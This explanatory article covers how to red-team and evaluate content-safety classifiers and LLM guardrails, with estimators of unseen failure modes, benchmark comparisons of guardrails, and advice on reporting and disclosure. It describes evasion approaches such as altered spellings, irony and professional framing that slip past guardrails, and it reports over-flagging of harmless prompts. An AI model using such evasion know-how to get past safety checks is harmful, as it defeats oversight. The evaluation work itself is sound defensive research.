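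The same argument applies to attacks, and it's a good reason not to judge them by success rate alone. Suppose an attack beats 90% of weak classifiers and 10% of strong ones. If there are equal numbers of each, a classifier that withstands the attack is nine times as likely to be strong as weak. If the attack instead beats 85% of strong classifiers, one that withstands it is only 1.5 times as likely to be strong. Withstanding five independent attacks of this second kind is slightly weaker evidence of strength than withstanding one of the first. These rates are illustrative, and measuring the real ones requires running the attack on classifiers whose strength is already known. Testers should include such classifiers when they can, because an attack that beats every classifier can't show which is better.

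### How many failure modes remain unseen

Once testers have sorted a classifier's failures into modes, they can get a rough idea of how many modes they have missed from the number they have seen only once. If that number is high, there are probably other modes they haven't found yet.

The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise. Let n be the number of failures and f₁ the number of modes that appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next failure belongs to an unseen mode is

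U = f₁ / n

If 200 failures fall into 14 modes and five of those modes appear only once, U is 5/200, or 2.5%. With only five such modes, the estimate is rough, and the true chance could plausibly be 1% or 5%.

The 2.5% is the chance that the next failure will reveal a new mode. The chance for the next attempt is lower. If it took 1,000 attempts to find the 200 failures, about one attempt in 200 would reveal a new mode. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers divide the modes. If they decide that three of the five rare modes are forms of more common ones, the estimate falls to 1% without anyone testing another comment. A taxonomy like ProbeAgent's, with 505 groups for 961 failures, would give a very high estimate because it divides the failures so finely.

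Software testers already use the method. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares testing a program to surveying the insects in a rainforest. Ecologists catch a sample, identify the species and estimate how many species they have not yet found, and they have spent decades improving the statistics. Each input to the program corresponds to an insect, and each distinct behaviour of the program corresponds to a species.

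Böhme ran a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs, on software that reads image files. Böhme treated each different path through the program's code as a species.

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen once | Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

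After 12 hours, a tester could expect the fuzzer to find a new path about every minute and a half, and after 24 hours, about every 15 minutes. The tester could use these figures to decide when to stop. The time since the last discovery is a much worse guide because it can change by a factor of thousands within seconds.

The fuzzer had found no crashes. A first crash would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the chance that it reveals a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this use of the estimate for tests that find no errors.

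A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of species. It needs f₂, the number that appear exactly twice:

total ≈ S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number seen so far. If three of the 14 failure modes appear twice, the total is about 14 + 4.1, or 18, so roughly four modes remain unseen. Chao1 tends to give too low a figure when many species are very rare.

Both formulas assume that each failure is an independent draw from the same source, as if testers were picking misclassified comments at random from a year of traffic. An adaptive search breaks this assumption because it builds on what has already worked. If the software finds the 200 failures and then produces 800 more by varying one successful misspelling, the estimate falls from 2.5% to 5/1,000, or 0.5%, although the testers have learned nothing about other kinds of failure, such as irony or quotation.

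Fuzzers are adaptive too, and Böhme found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate in tests on six programs, especially in long runs, though they could miss sudden changes. Ten minutes into the image software run, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had reached a new part of the program. Searches on classifiers might show similar jumps when they find a new kind of disguise. They also collect hundreds of failures rather than millions of inputs, so there is less data to correct the bias.

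Testers can reduce the problem by counting one failure per seed, or by running separate searches from random seeds and checking how many modes each finds. They can also test the estimate by calculating it from the first 100 failures and seeing how many of the next 100 belong to new modes. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes similar checks for software, using programs where the right answer is known and changing what counts as one sample. None of these checks can reveal modes the search can't reach. For example, a search that never produces mixed-language text will find no failures on it, and its Good-Turing estimate won't include them.

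*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) assumes that the number of named failure modes in a given application grows logarithmically with the number of failures observed. If going from 100 failures to 200 adds two modes, going from 200 to 400 would add two more. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this curve by counting the modes in samples of different sizes. Anyone with a few hundred coded failures could do so.

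### Speed, cost and false alarms

Operators choosing a classifier also need to know how long it takes to run and how much it costs. For *BELLS-O*, Waibl and colleagues measured both alongside errors. Their main test of incoming prompts used 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. They ran it five times on most systems. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Type | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
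|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Guardrail | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Ministral 3B | General model | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| Lakera Guard | Guardrail | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guardrail | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 | $0.02 |

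The best guardrail and the best general models caught about the same share, but the guardrails were usually faster. Part of the difference comes from the set-up, since the researchers ran many guardrails on their own hardware and reached the general models over the internet. Guardrails were still about three times as fast when both were reached over the internet. Costs depend even more on the set-up. Processing prompts in batches cut Qwen3Guard's cost from $0.13 per thousand prompts to less than a cent.

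ShieldGemma is the fastest system in the table and the cheapest of those with a listed price. It flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts but missed more than four fifths of the harmful ones. Ministral flagged about five of the harmless prompts and gpt-oss-120b about one. All 300 were clearly harmless, and borderline ones would probably raise every system's false positive rate. The rate for Qwen3Guard's strict mode might rise the most, because Qwen3Guard presumably labels borderline text "controversial".

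The ranking changed on jailbreaks. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of them but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% and flagged 12.5%. Whether Lakera Guard's flags are mistakes depends on the operator's policy. Waibl and colleagues labelled harmless requests as harmless whatever their form, which suits an operator who cares about content. Many of the flags would be right for an operator who wanted to stop every attempt to manipulate a chatbot.

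The researchers also found a flaw in their own test. In an early run, Ministral 3B led by a wide margin with about 97%, but a related Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After another model paraphrased those prompts, Ministral's score fell to 94% while the other systems' scores barely moved. Ministral had apparently scored higher because the original prompts were in a related model's style. A report should therefore name any model that wrote the test cases, since those cases may favour classifiers from the same family.

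### The drop from public to new prompts

Richard Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, which also found guardrails answering harmful requests, reports the largest published gap between a guardrail's test score and its performance on new text. Young ran 1,445 prompts once through each of ten guardrail models and recorded whether they blocked the harmful prompts and allowed the rest.

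Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy, 85.3%. Young calculated a 95% interval of 83.4% to 87.1% by bootstrapping. He drew 1,445 results at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the accuracy. He did this 10,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the accuracies.

To compare models he used McNemar's test, which suits cases where every model sees the same prompts. It ignores prompts that both models get right or both get wrong. If b is the number that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second does, the test statistic is

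χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With b at 90 and c at 50, for example, χ² is 11.4. Ten models make 45 pairs, and some pairs would differ by chance, so Young set a stricter threshold than usual, which 11.4 would just pass. Qwen3Guard's lead over each of the other models was significant.

He then split the prompts into 1,300 from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. All nine models in his table of results did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. He suggests that the models may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that his results can't prove it.

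The mix of prompts could also explain the difference in scores. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guardrail that lets almost everything through would score much worse on the new set even if it handled both sets equally well. Readers can check this explanation using the published percentages, which determine how many prompts each model got right in total, among the harmful prompts, and among the new prompts. The only unknown is how each model did on the ten harmless new prompts, so the table gives ranges.

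| Model | Drop in accuracy | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 45.6 points | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 points | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 27.8 points | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The mix explains essentially all of Llama Guard's drop and most or all of ShieldGemma's. These models missed most harmful prompts in both sets. The mix explains almost none of the drop for the three most accurate models, which caught far fewer of the new prompts.

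Sample size doesn't explain the 57-point gap either, since the margin of error with 145 prompts is only about 8 points. That margin is still too large for ranking models on the new prompts, and several of the nine categories have only ten prompts each.

A better explanation is that the new prompts were harder and some of their labels are doubtful. Public prompts tend to ask for something harmful outright, while the new ones often present the request as research, security testing or customer service. Young counts 88% of the verdicts on "boundary cases" as misses, but one of those cases asks which household chemicals people should never mix, a safety question that most policies would permit. In another sample prompt, a bereaved customer asks for a late refund, which most guardrails aren't meant to block. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89, but the labels may still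 not match the policies these guardrails were built to enforce.

*BELLS-O* uses 300 plainly harmful prompts written for the test and 420 from public collections, which makes it possible to separate newness from difficulty. Qwen3Guard caught 91.0% of the new prompts and 97.9% of the public ones, WildGuard caught 85.0% and 96.7%, and Granite Guardian 3.3 caught 87.0% and 96.0%. These drops of 7 to 12 points are much smaller than the drops of 31 to 62 points for the same three models in Young's test. The two tests differ in other ways, including how they cover each type of harm and possibly how they treat "controversial" verdicts. But if memorised prompts were the main cause of Young's gap, new prompts of ordinary difficulty should also have caused a large drop.

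Contamination could still account for some of the 7 to 12 points. To measure it, testers could have people write new versions of public prompts, matched for subject and directness, and compare the results on each pair. Whatever the cause, a guardrail that catches nine in ten blunt requests may catch far fewer when the writer gives a professional excuse, so operators should test those requests separately.

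### What a report should contain

A report should give enough detail for others to repeat the test and understand what the rate means. The entries below describe the invented test from earlier, in which 240 of 400 altered comments passed and 150 of those still broke the policy.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier and date | Version 3.2, tested 2–6 November 2026 |
| Policy | Full text of the rule on insults, with its exceptions |
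| Threshold | 0.8, with no human review |
| Access | Scores and verdicts, no internals |
| Budget | One altered version per seed, 400 submissions |
| Seeds | 400 insults drawn at random from comments that moderators had removed, all caught before alteration |
| Source of the alterations | Named language model, with its version and the kinds of change allowed |
| Label checks | Three annotators read each comment that passed, without its seed |
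| Result | 240 passed and 150 were valid, or 37.5% (95% interval 33–42%) |
| Disputed labels | Rate between 30% and 45%, depending on how they are resolved |
| Valid failures per mode | Spelling 70, irony 45, coded words 30, layout 5 |
| False alarms | 12 of 400 harmless comments with the same kinds of change |
| No verdict | None |
| Sample cases | Two mild examples per mode |

The policy entry should include any instructions the classifier received. When Waibl and colleagues replaced a one-line instruction with a longer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. A comparison that gives every model the same instruction will favour some of them.

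Responses without a verdict should be reported separately. On the same test, the small general model gpt-oss-20b returned a verdict for only about 1,124 of the 1,400 prompts, and its published detection rate of 61.9% excludes the rest. If an operator let those prompts through, the real detection rate would be lower. Testers also have to decide how to count requests that a provider's own filter stops. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate on jailbreak-style prompts is 14.4% if those stops count as flags and 3.5% if they don't.

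*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) adds some useful measures for searches with a fixed query budget. It reports how many categories of threat a search reached, whether each failure recurs in independent trials, how far the failures differ from known attacks, and how many reported failures in a sample were found to be false when experts audited them. It also reports unique failures per unit of time, but this is hard to compare between teams with different computers, so unique failures per query is a better measure. Recurrence matters a great deal for a classifier that samples its reasoning, because a failure that happens once in 50 runs needs a different repair from one that happens every time.

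### Telling the vendor and testing the repair

The details that let another team repeat a test can also help people evade the classifier, so testers usually send the full results to the vendor first and publish less detail. The vendor needs the exact inputs, the verdicts, the classifier version and the rule that each input breaks. The public report can describe the failure mode, give its rate and show mild examples.

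Young told the organisations concerned before publishing and withheld his attack templates, though an appendix prints sample prompts. Waibl and colleagues share their test sets only with people who ask, partly because one set contains harmful answers. Restricted access lets other researchers check the work, but somebody has to review the requests. Advance notice to the vendor also helps less when anyone can download the classifier, because a new version doesn't repair the copies already in use.

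After a repair, testers should rerun the inputs that failed, but a classifier that passes them proves little on its own, because the vendor may have trained it on those inputs. New cases of the same failure mode show whether the repair generalises. Contrast cases show whether the classifier has started to flag harmless look-alikes, and a random sample of traffic shows whether it has become worse elsewhere. If contractors needed 20 minutes to find each failure before the repair, timing them again gives another measure of progress. These tests should all use the same threshold and budget as before.

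Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing, and so had no findings to report to those vendors. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by borrowing from how software companies handle security flaws. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems and rules of conduct for researchers. It calls on companies to run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and to promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. It also proposes shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone the flaw affects, which would be useful when several companies build guardrails on the same base model.

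A useful report of a classifier failure has to show a pattern, with a rate and a comparison. A security researcher can often show a flaw with one working example, and the company can fix the faulty code, but a single missed insult shows only that the classifier makes mistakes, which the vendor already knows. The report also has to quote the policy, because the vendor may reply that the classifier was right.
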